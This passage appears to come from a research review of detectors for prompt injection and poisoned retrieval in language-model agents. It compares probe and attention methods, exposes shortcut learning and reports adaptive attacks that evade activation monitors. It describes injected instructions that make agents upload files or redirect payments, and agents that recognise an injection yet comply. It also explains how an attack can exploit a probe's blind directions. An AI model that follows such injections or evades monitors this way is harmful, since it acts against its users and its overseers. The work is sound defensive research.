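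The age of the methods does not explain the results either. The exposure probe is the newest of the three. Dong and colleagues had measured its AUROC at 0.93 or higher on Gemma-4-31B, but it scored 0.68 on a closely related model in Gupta and Tembey's comparison. It ranked first of the five methods on Qwen and last on Gemma, so a defender could not have used the results on one model to choose the best detector for the other. Part of the difference comes from the mix of attacks, because some of these signals respond more strongly to successful attacks and others to failed ones. The comparison did not include TaskTracker or InstructDetector, whose published scores still come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

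## Comparisons of attacks that succeed with attacks that fail

A detector of injected instructions could respond to the presence of an instruction in the retrieved text, the model's recognition of that text as an attack, or the text's influence on the answer. These do not always occur together. A model may easily recognise and refuse a crude demand to ignore all previous instructions, while a subtler instruction may change the answer without any sign of recognition. In Gupta and Tembey's comparison, PIShield and Attention Tracker had the same overall AUROC on Qwen, 0.79, but scoring successful and failed attacks separately showed that the two detectors had almost opposite strengths.

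### Role probes and the Jacobian lens

The comparison covered PIShield, Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and two signals drawn from research on how models represent text.

A chat model's input has markers that assign each stretch of text a role, such as system (the operator's instructions), user or tool (outside data). Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which role the model's activations reflect by training linear role probes to predict the role from a token's activation. They trained the probes on the same web text placed inside the markers for each of five roles, so the probes could learn only from the effect of the markers.

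The researchers then applied the probes to real user messages that they had marked as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, so the activations depended more on how the text sounded than on its marker. In another test, they injected a request for an agent to upload a private file. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the request's activations least resembled user text, and 70% when they resembled it most. Gupta and Tembey used a different score, the average probability of the system role over a sample of tokens from the external content. They call this adaptation exploratory.

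The Jacobian lens converts an activation into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute one matrix for each layer ℓ:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t

Here *h*_ℓ,t is the activation of token *t* at layer ℓ, and *h*_final,t′ is the final-layer activation of the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first activation would alter the second. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 ordinary prompts removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives every word in the vocabulary a score. In one example, the highest-scoring words indicated that a Claude model had identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection.

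Gupta and Tembey built a detector by training a classifier on how highly the lens ranked words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The classifier also uses the first 20 tokens of the response.

### Results for the five signals

A separate language model judged each model's responses to the 2,000 attacks twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially followed the injected instruction, so quoting it or warning about it did not count. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen3.6-35B and 569 on Gemma-4-26B. Gupta and Tembey compared the successful and failed attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. None of the detectors used the outcomes in training.

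| Detector (AUROC) | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and the Jacobian lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, and the other three methods did the reverse. All ten differences exceed their 95% margins of error. On Gemma, the Jacobian lens could hardly distinguish successful attacks from harmless prompts.

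A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its two scores, weighted by the share *s* of attacks that succeeded:

AUROC = *s* · AUROC_successful + (1 − *s*) · AUROC_failed

On Qwen, 40% of the attacks succeeded (*s* = 0.4), which gives both PIShield and Attention Tracker 0.79. PIShield would have led 0.87 to 0.72 if only 10% had succeeded, and Attention Tracker would have led 0.90 to 0.69 if 80% had. The mix of attacks also explains why the exposure probe came last on Gemma, where 72% of the attacks failed. On successful attacks alone, the probe came second on both models.

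### Possible reasons for the difference

Gupta and Tembey attribute the difference to what each detector measures. PIShield and the Jacobian lens pick up signs of an attack, which may be strongest when an injection is blatant and therefore easier for the model to refuse. Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring how much the injected text influences the answer, because a model has to draw information from the external content to follow an instruction in it.

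The exposure probe does not fit this explanation well. Like PIShield, it was trained on labels that mark whether an injection is present, and it uses a single activation at the end of the prompt. Yet it did better on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey trained it on agents' tool results from AgentDojo, and PIShield on other pairs of clean and injected prompts. The choice of training examples may therefore matter as much as the definition of the label.

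The successful and failed attacks were also different texts, and a detector could have responded to any differences in length, wording or source. The researchers made this worse by replacing some failed attacks with rewritten versions that succeeded. On Gemma, the rewritten versions made up 234 of the 569 successes (41%), and all came from the same rewriting method. On Qwen, they made up only 53 of 800, too few to explain PIShield's result. Even if PIShield had ranked all 53 below every harmless prompt, its AUROC on the other 747 successes would have been 0.68, far below its 0.898 on failed attacks.

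The researchers tested two models of similar size and adapted every method to one prompt format. The exposure probe, for example, had been trained on multi-turn agent runs but was used to classify single prompts. Both authors work at Operant AI, a security vendor, although they developed none of the five methods. The results are stronger evidence that detectors differ in which attacks they catch than of how much they would differ in another system.

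### Separate probes for presence and breach

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested the distinction more directly, by training one probe on the presence of an injection and another on breach. Both probes use the same measurement. For each attention head, it is the share of attention from the prompt's last token that goes to the developer's instructions rather than to the data:

ρ = *S*_instructions / (*S*_instructions + *S*_data)

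If a head gives 30% of its attention to the instructions, 10% to the data and the rest to formatting tokens, ρ is 0.75. If an injection shifts these shares to 12% and 28%, ρ falls to 0.3.

The presence probe trains on clean and attacked inputs. The breach probe trains only on attacked inputs, each labeled by running the model on it once and checking whether the model followed the injection. The researchers tested both probes on four tasks, using six models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and six versions of the developer's instructions.

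The presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. The breach probe reached 0.953 on the same problem, with task averages from 0.919 for translation to 0.982 for sentiment classification. Since both probes use the same attention ratios, the difference comes from their labels and training examples. They also relied on largely different attention heads. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads per task, and the breach probe typically used 100 to 300.

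BASIS rejects an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Qin and colleagues compared this rule with rejecting every detected injection, using 500 attacks on a sentiment classifier built on Qwen3-8B. With the simplest developer instructions, 322 of the attacks failed. A detector that checks only for the presence of an injection rejected all 322, although the model would have completed the user's task. BASIS rejected 12.4% of them, and only 1.6% of all 500 attacks both passed the check and succeeded. With the strongest instructions, every attack failed and BASIS rejected none. BASIS avoided fewer of these unnecessary rejections on other tasks. For translation, it rejected 31% of the attacks that would have failed, averaged over the six models.

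The two-stage design contributed little. A single probe trained to separate breaches from everything else, including clean inputs, reached an AUROC of 0.949, almost the same as the breach probe's 0.953. The important choice was to train on outcomes. This requires labels from the model and task that the operator wants to protect, but not many. On Qwen3-8B, 100 training examples were enough for an AUROC above 0.95.

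Qin and colleagues also tested BASIS against attacks adapted by someone with access to its scores. In the hardest of four conditions, the share of breaches that BASIS caught fell from 94% to 73%, and 12 of 50 attacks (24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%) both succeeded and evaded BASIS. In the other three conditions, no successful attack evaded it.

Despite Attention Tracker's weakness on failed attacks in other tests, the BASIS results show that attention can reveal a failed injection, at least when the injection is conspicuous. In Qin and colleagues' tests, Attention Tracker detected the presence of injections with an AUROC of 1.000, even though the tests included settings in which every attack failed. The attacks followed a few standard patterns, and a presence probe trained on any one pattern detected the others perfectly. Gupta and Tembey used harder and more varied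 attacks.

The success of an attack is harder to predict for an agent, because many turns may pass between the injection and the harmful action. Dong and colleagues trained two probes on Qwen3-8B, one to detect exposure to an injection and the other to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. In unfamiliar settings, the AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98 for exposure and 0.83 to 0.89 for eventual success.

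### Recognition without resistance

A model can recognise an injection and still fail to resist it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection that their exposure probe flagged. A second language model checked the agent's written reasoning and next action.

| Reasoning and action | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the risk, but did not take a defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
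| Did not mention the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

The model recognised the risk in 438 turns but failed to act on it in 68% of them. The 47% is not a breach rate, because more than half of the turns in runs where the attack ultimately failed also lacked an explicit defence. The turns came from particularly difficult settings, and Qwen3-8B was the most vulnerable of the eight models in the study.

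Even prompting the model to reason about injections did not always close this gap. Dong and colleagues describe a run in which the agent correctly distinguished the user's request for a restaurant from the injected task in its reasoning. It found a suitable restaurant, then sent the email requested in the injection.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, found a similar gap without using activations. They asked 15 models to carry out user tasks on webpages containing injections, most of which came from real websites. In a separate test, they asked the same models whether the pages contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model had followed an injection, it flagged that page when asked. The published error rates imply that the models flagged an average of about 79% of all the attacked pages, so they were nearly as likely to flag pages whose injections they had followed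 as attacked pages in general. The comparison is rough, because models that followed more injections count for more in the 74%. Some flags also reflect general suspicion. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged nearly all the attacked pages, but also 21% of the clean ones.

Less often, a model openly recognises an attack in its answer and then complies with it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports six such cases in 5,200 runs. In some, the model warned about the page's content while returning the output the injection requested.

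Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the point in the network where recognizing an attack separates from complying with it. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, a linear probe could tell attacks from harmless requests with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. In runs where the model had complied, the researchers then replaced the last prompt token's activation with the average from runs where it had resisted. This rarely changed the outcome up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist about 90% of the time.

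That experiment gives stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of detector scores because it tests the effect of changing the activation. The researchers also used prompts that sometimes produced compliance and sometimes resistance, so differences in wording cannot explain the different outcomes. On those prompts, the replacement at layer 24 raised the rate of resistance from 57% to 93%. The same prompts also show a limit on predicting breaches. If random sampling can lead to either outcome, a detector that measures only the prompt gives the same score in both cases and cannot predict which will occur.

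Most of this evidence comes from instructions in the user's own message. In a set of 600 injections hidden in retrieved text, replacing the activation worked no better than adding random noise of the same size. Wen, Liu and colleagues had a 95% success rate on a smaller set of hidden injections when they used activations from direct attacks instead. The effect was also weaker in reasoning models and agents, where the decision to comply may develop over many tokens.

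### What each kind of detector can miss

A presence detector can perform worse on attacks that succeed than on attacks that fail. On Qwen, PIShield ranked a random successful attack above a random harmless prompt only 64% of the time (an AUROC of 0.64), compared with an AUROC of 0.898 for failed attacks. An operator who saw only the result for failed attacks would greatly overestimate the detector's protection. Presence detectors can also do well on successful attacks. Dong and colleagues tested their exposure probes on injections rewritten until they compromised the agent, and the AUROCs were 0.999 and 0.992 on the two models tested.

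A detector of influence, by contrast, may miss a dormant injection, one that has failed so far but could succeed later. In Qin and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-32B, the average predicted chance of breach was 79% with the simplest developer instructions and 16% with the strongest. An operator who simplified the instructions could therefore make a dormant injection dangerous without changing the document or the model.

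Whether a detector should flag failed attacks depends on what the operator does with an alarm. An operator who wants to find and remove planted documents needs to detect them even when the attack fails. To decide whether an agent may send an email, the operator needs to know whether the injection has influenced that action. The same choice arises for false facts, as in the re-test of RevPRAG. A single AUROC over all attacks does not show which of these tasks a detector can do.

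## Tests with matched harmless text

A detector's test score depends on the harmless text in the test as well as on the attacks. A probe learns whatever separates the positive and negative examples in its training data, and this may be a shortcut, a feature that merely happens to accompany the attacks. Document length could be a shortcut in D-SCAN's benchmark, where Kumar and Sahaym found that word count alone separated poisoned documents from clean ones almost perfectly. The most direct way to test whether a probe relies on a shortcut is to give it harmless text with the same feature.

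### Why held-out data can hide a shortcut

Suppose all the attacks in a collection come from customer-support tickets and all the harmless texts come from an encyclopedia. A probe that only distinguishes tickets from encyclopedia articles will classify every training example correctly. If researchers hold back a fifth of the collection for testing, they will measure perfect accuracy again, because the held-back attacks are also tickets. In use, the probe would raise an alarm on every harmless ticket, but the test can't reveal this because it contains no harmless tickets.

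In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this problem in probes that detect harmful requests from users. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the datasets they were trained on. The researchers then had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests from two of the datasets to break the pattern, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes had mostly learned how people phrase harmful requests. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using activations, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original held-out examples.

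### Leaving out a whole dataset

Testing on another dataset can reveal a shortcut that is specific to one dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, injections and ordinary text. Six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so any feature that identified one of these 11 also revealed the label. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

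A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets before splitting them, and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. A random attack ranked below a random harmless prompt 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Results on individual datasets were hard to predict. The Llama probe flagged 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, without having trained on any of them, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B flagged none. The Llama probe also raised false alarms on 17% of a set of harmless emails from the company Enron when it had not trained on Enron emails, and on less than 1% when it had.

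The overall AUROC may exaggerate the loss because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes (Fomin merged two related datasets), and their scales can differ. A harmless prompt scored by one probe can then get a higher score than an attack scored by another, even if each probe ranks its own cases well. But accuracy also fell by 1 to 25 percentage points on all six datasets that had their own test sets.

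Shortcuts are a plausible cause of the gap, but Fomin does not claim to have proved this. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from features of its activations with 96.6% accuracy, so the information for a shortcut was available. When Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. Removing the directions in activation space that best identified the datasets raised accuracy on one set of attacks by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, so those directions evidently also carried some useful information about attacks. Part of the gap may instead arise because an unfamiliar dataset can contain kinds of attack that the probe has never encountered.

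Fomin tried seven standard ways to make a classifier depend less on its source datasets, and none closed the gap. David and Fomin (2026) had more success in a follow-up paper, *Prompted to Discriminate*, by changing the model's input. After the user's message, they add a short instruction telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe uses the activation at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the extra computation, so the instruction does not affect the answer the user receives.

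In leave-one-dataset-out tests on nine datasets with attacks, the added instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model, which had little room to improve. It helped in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for a classification mattered more than naming the classes. The meaningless labels A and B produced similar gains, while an instruction to read the message carefully had little effect on Llama or Gemma.

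The labels mattered at a strict threshold. With no added instruction, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. It caught 51% when the instruction used the labels "malicious" and "benign", and 22% when it used "A" and "B". An operator who compared only AUROCs would have judged the two sets of labels equally good. All the datasets consisted of chat-style prompts, so David and Fomin do not show that the method helps with injections in tool results.

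A leave-one-dataset-out test cannot reveal a shortcut that works in every dataset. For example, if injected text always makes a document longer, a probe that relies on length will do well on each held-out dataset. Finding this shortcut requires testing the probe on harmless documents that are as long as the injected ones.

### Banners filled with gibberish

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, ran this kind of test on an agent that operates websites. They replayed 80 browsing sessions through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes both screenshots and text, and put an injection into one step of each session. The test set had only 20 sessions, so there were only 20 attacks for each injection location. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for injections in a visible banner on the page, but only 0.771 for those in tool results and 0.705 for those in the page's accessibility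 tree, a text description of its contents.

As a baseline, the researchers trained a classifier on four numbers: the step number, the session length, the prompt length, and the difference in prompt length between the step and the same step without the injection. For banners, the baseline reached only 0.614, because an image adds almost no tokens to the prompt. On both text channels it reached 1.000, well above the probe, because in this test the difference in length is always zero for a clean step and positive for an attacked one. A deployed monitor could not use this baseline, because it has no clean copy of the prompt. But the result shows that a perfect score on these two channels would not be evidence that a detector recognises an instruction.

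The four numbers do not explain why the probe succeeded with banners, so Li and colleagues changed the banner's contents but kept its position, size, font and colour. They scored the new versions with the same probe.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the attack against this banner (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.33–0.65) |
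| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.59–0.87) |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.97–1.00) |

The probe separated gibberish from clean steps as well as it separated attacks from clean steps, but it could not distinguish gibberish from attacks. It seems to have responded mainly to the presence of a banner with text on it. The meaning of the text may also have mattered somewhat, since the attack scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of the 20 sessions, but there were only five different harmless instructions. The gibberish also kept the attacks' punctuation and capitals, so the probe may have responded to those features. With only 20 attacks, the confidence intervals are too wide to settle these questions.

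On the text channels, the probes did worse than chance at telling attacks from harmless text of roughly the same length. Their AUROC was 0.355 for the accessibility tree and 0.362 for tool results, so they usually ranked the harmless text as more suspicious.

### Clean twins and look-alikes for text agents

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, ran a much larger test on six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, with about 23,000 agent runs per model. They examined Dong and colleagues' exposure probes, which had scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on AgentDojo. The usual test compares the moment just after the agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. The two classes therefore differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read, as well as in whether that text contains an injection.

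To measure how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven statistics of the conversation, without using the model at all. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool results, and whether the latest message is a tool result. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool result, and all tool results combined. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. With only the position statistics, it scored 0.80 to 0.86. The exposure probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the same test, so most of their apparent success could have come from the same information.

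The researchers then built harmless cases to match the attacks. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file containing it. In the attack, the file also contains a formatted block, addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name, with a request to pay someone else. The clean twin is the same moment in a run where the file contains only the bill. The look-alike keeps the formatted block but replaces the request with a notice that a planning meeting has moved to Friday. Another harmless case replaces the block with an ordinary sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. A plain-text attack keeps the payment request but drops the formatting. A probe that responds to the injected request should flag only the two attacks.

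The AUROC of the seven-statistic classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins. The exposure probes did better, with a median of 0.87 over the six models, so they detect something about the injection. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. The probes can raise this many false alarms despite an AUROC of 0.87 because AUROC measures only how often attacks score higher than twins. Both can score above 0.5 if the probe has learned to score this point in a conversation as suspicious.

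### What changes when training includes matched cases

Kale and Vishwanath next added matched cases to the training data. For each attack that used the formatted block, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as negatives, and a plain-text version as a positive. They also included all the other moments from the clean runs. For each model, the twins and look-alikes numbered about 450 to 580 each, a small addition to the 12,000 to 19,000 existing negatives.

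For each type of case, the table shows the share that the probes flagged at the default threshold, as a median over the six models. In the tests on seen applications, the probes were trained on other tasks in the same applications. In the tests on new applications, they were trained on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested on the other two.

| Test case | Standard probe, seen applications | Matched training, seen applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
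|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack (should be flagged) | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new probes used a different type of linear classifier as well as different training data, and both changes contributed to the improvement. When the researchers trained the new type of classifier on the standard data, it flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in seen applications. The change of classifier therefore explains about a third of the improvement on twins and almost none on look-alikes.

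Adding clean twins and adding look-alikes corrected different shortcuts. With the new classifier, clean twins alone reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Look-alikes alone reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left those on twins at 37%. Clean data helped more when it came from the same moments as the attacks. When the same number of clean moments came from other points in the conversation, the probe still flagged 45% of twins.

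The correction for formatting carried over only partly to other formats. The harmless look-alikes in the training data all used the same AgentDojo attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the new probe flagged 49% of them in seen applications, compared with 11% for the template used in the training look-alikes. The probe may have learned that the other two formats always indicate an attack, because its training data included them only in attacks.

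### Detection in new applications

In new applications, the probes with matched training still raised few false alarms, but they flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks. Their scores were lower overall in these applications, so some attacks fell below the threshold even though they scored higher than their clean twins. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean twins triggered an alarm, the effect of matched training varied widely by model. Compared with the standard probe, it raised the share of formatted attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% on Qwen3-8B. The share hardly changed on gpt-oss-20b and fell slightly on two Nemotron models. On Qwen3.5-9B, both probes caught less than a third of these attacks.

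The agent had ignored many of the attacks that the new probe missed. On Qwen3.5-9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of the new application's normal tool results, the agent had obeyed 8% of the attacks that the probe missed and 49% of those it caught. The pattern was similar on three other models but absent on gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B. For an operator who mainly wants to prevent harmful actions, such misses matter less than the overall detection rate suggests.

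### The cost of false alarms

When a probe serves as a first filter, each false alarm triggers one run of a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many of these checks would be needed for a million tool results, 1% of which contained an attack. For each probe, the table shows the number of checks and the share of successful attacks flagged, meaning attacks in which the agent carried out the injected task.

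| Applications | Threshold | Standard probe: checks | Successful attacks flagged | Matched training: checks | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Default | 315,000 | 100% | 74,000 | 99% |
| Seen | Flags 1% of normal results in training applications | 20,000 | 79% | 21,000 | 95% |
| Seen | Flags 1% of normal results in the tested application | 18,000 | 86% | 31,000 | 94% |
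| New | Default | 290,000 | 100% | 41,000 | 88% |
| New | Flags 1% of normal results in training applications | 60,000 | 80% | 37,000 | 82% |
| New | Flags 1% of normal results in the tested application | 23,000 | 87% | 21,000 | 74% |

At the default threshold, in applications seen in training, matched training cuts the number of checks by about three quarters and loses almost no successful attacks. If each check takes a second, this saves about 67 hours per million results. But if only 10,000 of those results are attacks, at most 14% of the matched-trained probe's alarms would be real, compared with 3% for the standard probe.

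In the last row, where the operator sets the threshold using normal traffic from the new application, the standard probe gives better detection than the matched-trained probe for nearly the same number of checks. Clean twins are normal tool results, so a threshold that only 1% of normal results exceed is above most of their scores. It prevents most of the false alarms that the position shortcut would cause, but doesn't remove the shortcut from the probe.

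Matched training keeps an advantage when normal traffic contains many harmless instructions. If a quarter of the normal results in a new application contained one, the researchers project 54,000 checks for the standard probe and 33,000 for the new one at the threshold in the last row. The detection rates are uncertain because they come from 48 to 318 successful attacks per model. In seen applications, with the threshold set on the training applications, the new probe was clearly better than the standard one on only three of the six models.

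### A classifier that reads only the text

Matched training data also works for a detector that does not use activations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the latest tool result. After matched training, it flagged 8% of clean twins and 4% of look-alikes in seen applications, fewer than the new probe did. Its AUROC against clean twins was 0.99 in seen applications, compared with 0.98 for the probe. In new applications, the classifier's AUROC was 0.99 and the probe's was 0.92.

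In applications seen in training, the probe flagged 96% of plain-text attacks and the text classifier flagged 85%. With thresholds carried over from the training applications to new ones, the probe flagged 82% of successful attacks and the text classifier flagged 38%. When the thresholds were set on the new application's own traffic, the text classifier did better, flagging 87% to the probe's 74%.

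The test may overstate how well the text classifier generalises, because the new applications had new tools and tasks but the same attack templates. A classifier that counts words can recognise these templates in any application, and its score would probably fall more than the probe's if the attacks used new wording. Within each application, AgentDojo also reuses the attacker's bank account or email address, which either detector could learn. A detector can still score highly on this benchmark without activations, as the RoBERTa text classifier did on RevPRAG's HotpotQA data.

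### A matched test for poisoned facts

For RevPRAG or D-SCAN, a clean twin would be the same question with the documents the retriever would have returned without the poison. D-SCAN's benchmark comes close, because Ren and colleagues tested a clean and a poisoned case for each question. In RevPRAG's benchmark, even the questions differed between the clean and poisoned cases.

Dahal and Xiong also ran each question with clean and with poisoned documents, but they tested defences and detectors that don't use activations. One detector, based on retrieval scores, intercepted 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, but none when all five were. A detector that compares passages' scores may have no difference to detect when every passage is poisoned.

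Comparing each poisoned prompt with a clean version of the same prompt would not be enough, because the planted passages differ from ordinary documents in more than accuracy. A language model writes them specifically to support a claim, as Mohanty and colleagues describe, while an encyclopedia article may mention the answer only in passing. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising text that a language model wrote to answer a particular question.

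Matched harmless passages would remove this shortcut. In the mountain example, the same language model would write passages stating that Fuji is the highest mountain and others stating that Everest is, using the same instructions and length. Each set would take the same positions among the five retrieved documents. If RevPRAG flagged the Everest passages as often as the Fuji passages, its signal would not depend on whether the answer was false. For D-SCAN, the test would show whether attention also concentrates on a true passage that states the answer outright.

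In the RevPRAG paper, the test closest to using matched harmless text added spelling and grammar mistakes to the clean documents. Tan and colleagues added none to the poisoned documents, because they expected poison to be well written. The mistakes made the clean documents less like the poison, whereas matched text has to be more like it.

True and false passages written in the same style can still differ in whether they contradict what the model learned in training. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on LLaMA-3-8B can detect such a conflict with about 80% accuracy. A thorough test would therefore need all four combinations:

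| | Agrees with what the model learned | Contradicts what the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| True passage | Everest is the highest mountain | A new minister took office after the model's training ended |
| False passage | The previous minister is still in office | Fuji is the highest mountain |

A benchmark built from well-known facts mostly contains true text that agrees with what the model learned and false text that conflicts with it, so a probe that detected only conflict could score well. In use, that probe would flag accurate news of a new minister and pass an outdated claim that matches the model's training data. These errors would be especially harmful in a RAG system, which is meant to supply facts the model hasn't learned.

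Much of the material for a test with matched harmless text already exists. For each question, *FutureBench* (2026) provides three passages of similar length in the same news style, all written by Gemini-3-Flash. One supports the correct answer, one supports a false answer, and one doesn't contain the answer. The benchmark measures how models respond to these passages and does not test detectors. No published test of RevPRAG or D-SCAN appears to use true passages written in the style of the poison.

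## Tests with inputs adapted to avoid one detector

Testing a detector on matched harmless text can show that it raises alarms for the wrong reason, while adaptive attacks test whether it misses real attacks. Adaptive attacks lower detection in most published tests, but the size of the drop varies widely. So does how much of the attack's effect remains after it has been adapted to avoid the detector.

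### Blind directions and the attacker's constraints

Suppose a detector gives each input *x* a score *s*(*x*) and has an alarm threshold *t*. Let *E* be the set of all inputs that have the effect the attacker wants. An attacker can evade the detector if

*s*(*x*) < *t* for at least one *x* in *E*

To rule this out, the defender would need every member of *E* to score at least *t*. No test set can establish that, because *E* contains far more texts than anyone could try.

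If a linear probe has the score *w*·*a* + *b*, changing the activation *a* by *d* changes the score by *w*·*d*, which is zero whenever *d* is at right angles to *w*. An activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to *w*. In the invented TaskTracker example, with *w* = (3, −1, −2) and *b* = −1, the ordinary passage (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) scored −1.3. Adding (1, 1, 1) changes the score by 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so the probe gives the same low score to (1.1, 1.4, 1.1), whatever that change does to the model's behaviour.

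Such directions could matter in practice. Wen, Liu and colleagues made Qwen3-4B resist injections by replacing its activation at layer 24, and also tried changing the activation along only a few directions. Changing it along one direction made the model resist in 33% of cases, changing it along eight did so in 81%, and replacing all 2,560 numbers did so in 90.5%. A linear probe measures one direction. At least seven of those eight dimensions are at right angles to any direction it uses, so a single probe cannot measure everything that affects compliance.

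An attacker writes text and cannot set activations directly. There may be no text that produces the required activation, and text that does may no longer work as an attack. In the TaskTracker paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that if an instruction is subtle enough to avoid detection, the model may miss it too. The attacker also rarely knows the user's request, which affects both of the activations that TaskTracker compares. The researchers tried twice to bring an attack's activations closer to those of the user's task, and failed both times. Across three models, the adapted attacks had average distances of 1.00 to 1.65, compared with 0.18 to 0.55 for clean text. However, two hand-written attempts by a detector's own developers are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

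Neither a blind direction nor a failed attempt at evasion is therefore enough to show whether a usable evasion exists. Experiments are needed to measure how often evasion works and what the attacker has to give up to achieve it.

### A one-layer probe under adaptive attack

Wen, Liu and colleagues tested a linear probe at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, the layer where their intervention had the clearest effect. In a test with 100 harmless requests that they had filled with words common in injections, the probe's AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a text classifier from ProtectAI. The probe also caught every attack in five standard disguises, such as altered spelling. A probe at the first layer caught only 13% of the attacks with altered spelling.

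The researchers then adapted the attacks to evade the layer-24 probe, using their full access to the model and the probe's score. They set both detectors to flag 5% of harmless requests.

| Detector | Original attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at layer 24 | 100% | 47.5% |
| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60.0% |

In this test, the adapted attacks evaded the probe, and the model still complied with them. The probe's success against standard disguises did not predict this result, because those disguises change how a text looks without regard to any detector, whereas the adapted attacks targeted this probe's score.

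The text classifier's results barely changed because nobody had adapted the attacks to it. They show that the evasion was specific to the probe, not that the classifier is robust. If the two detectors miss attacks independently, at least one would catch 1 − 0.525 × 0.400 = 79% of the adapted attacks. If the classifier catches everything the probe catches, the two together would catch only 60%. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a complementary signal, not a standalone defence.

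All the rates in the table are multiples of 1/40, which suggests the test may have used only 40 attacks. If so, the text classifier detected just one fewer attack after the inputs were adapted, and the 95% confidence interval for the probe's 47.5% is about 33% to 63%. The test also used one small model and put the injections in the user's message instead of in retrieved text.

Adapted attacks weakened other detectors less. BASIS still caught 73% of breaches in its hardest adaptive test, and Choudhary and colleagues note that adapted attacks on the Attention-Variance Filter succeeded less often than attacks on an undefended system. But other researchers have published attacks that defeat activation monitors.

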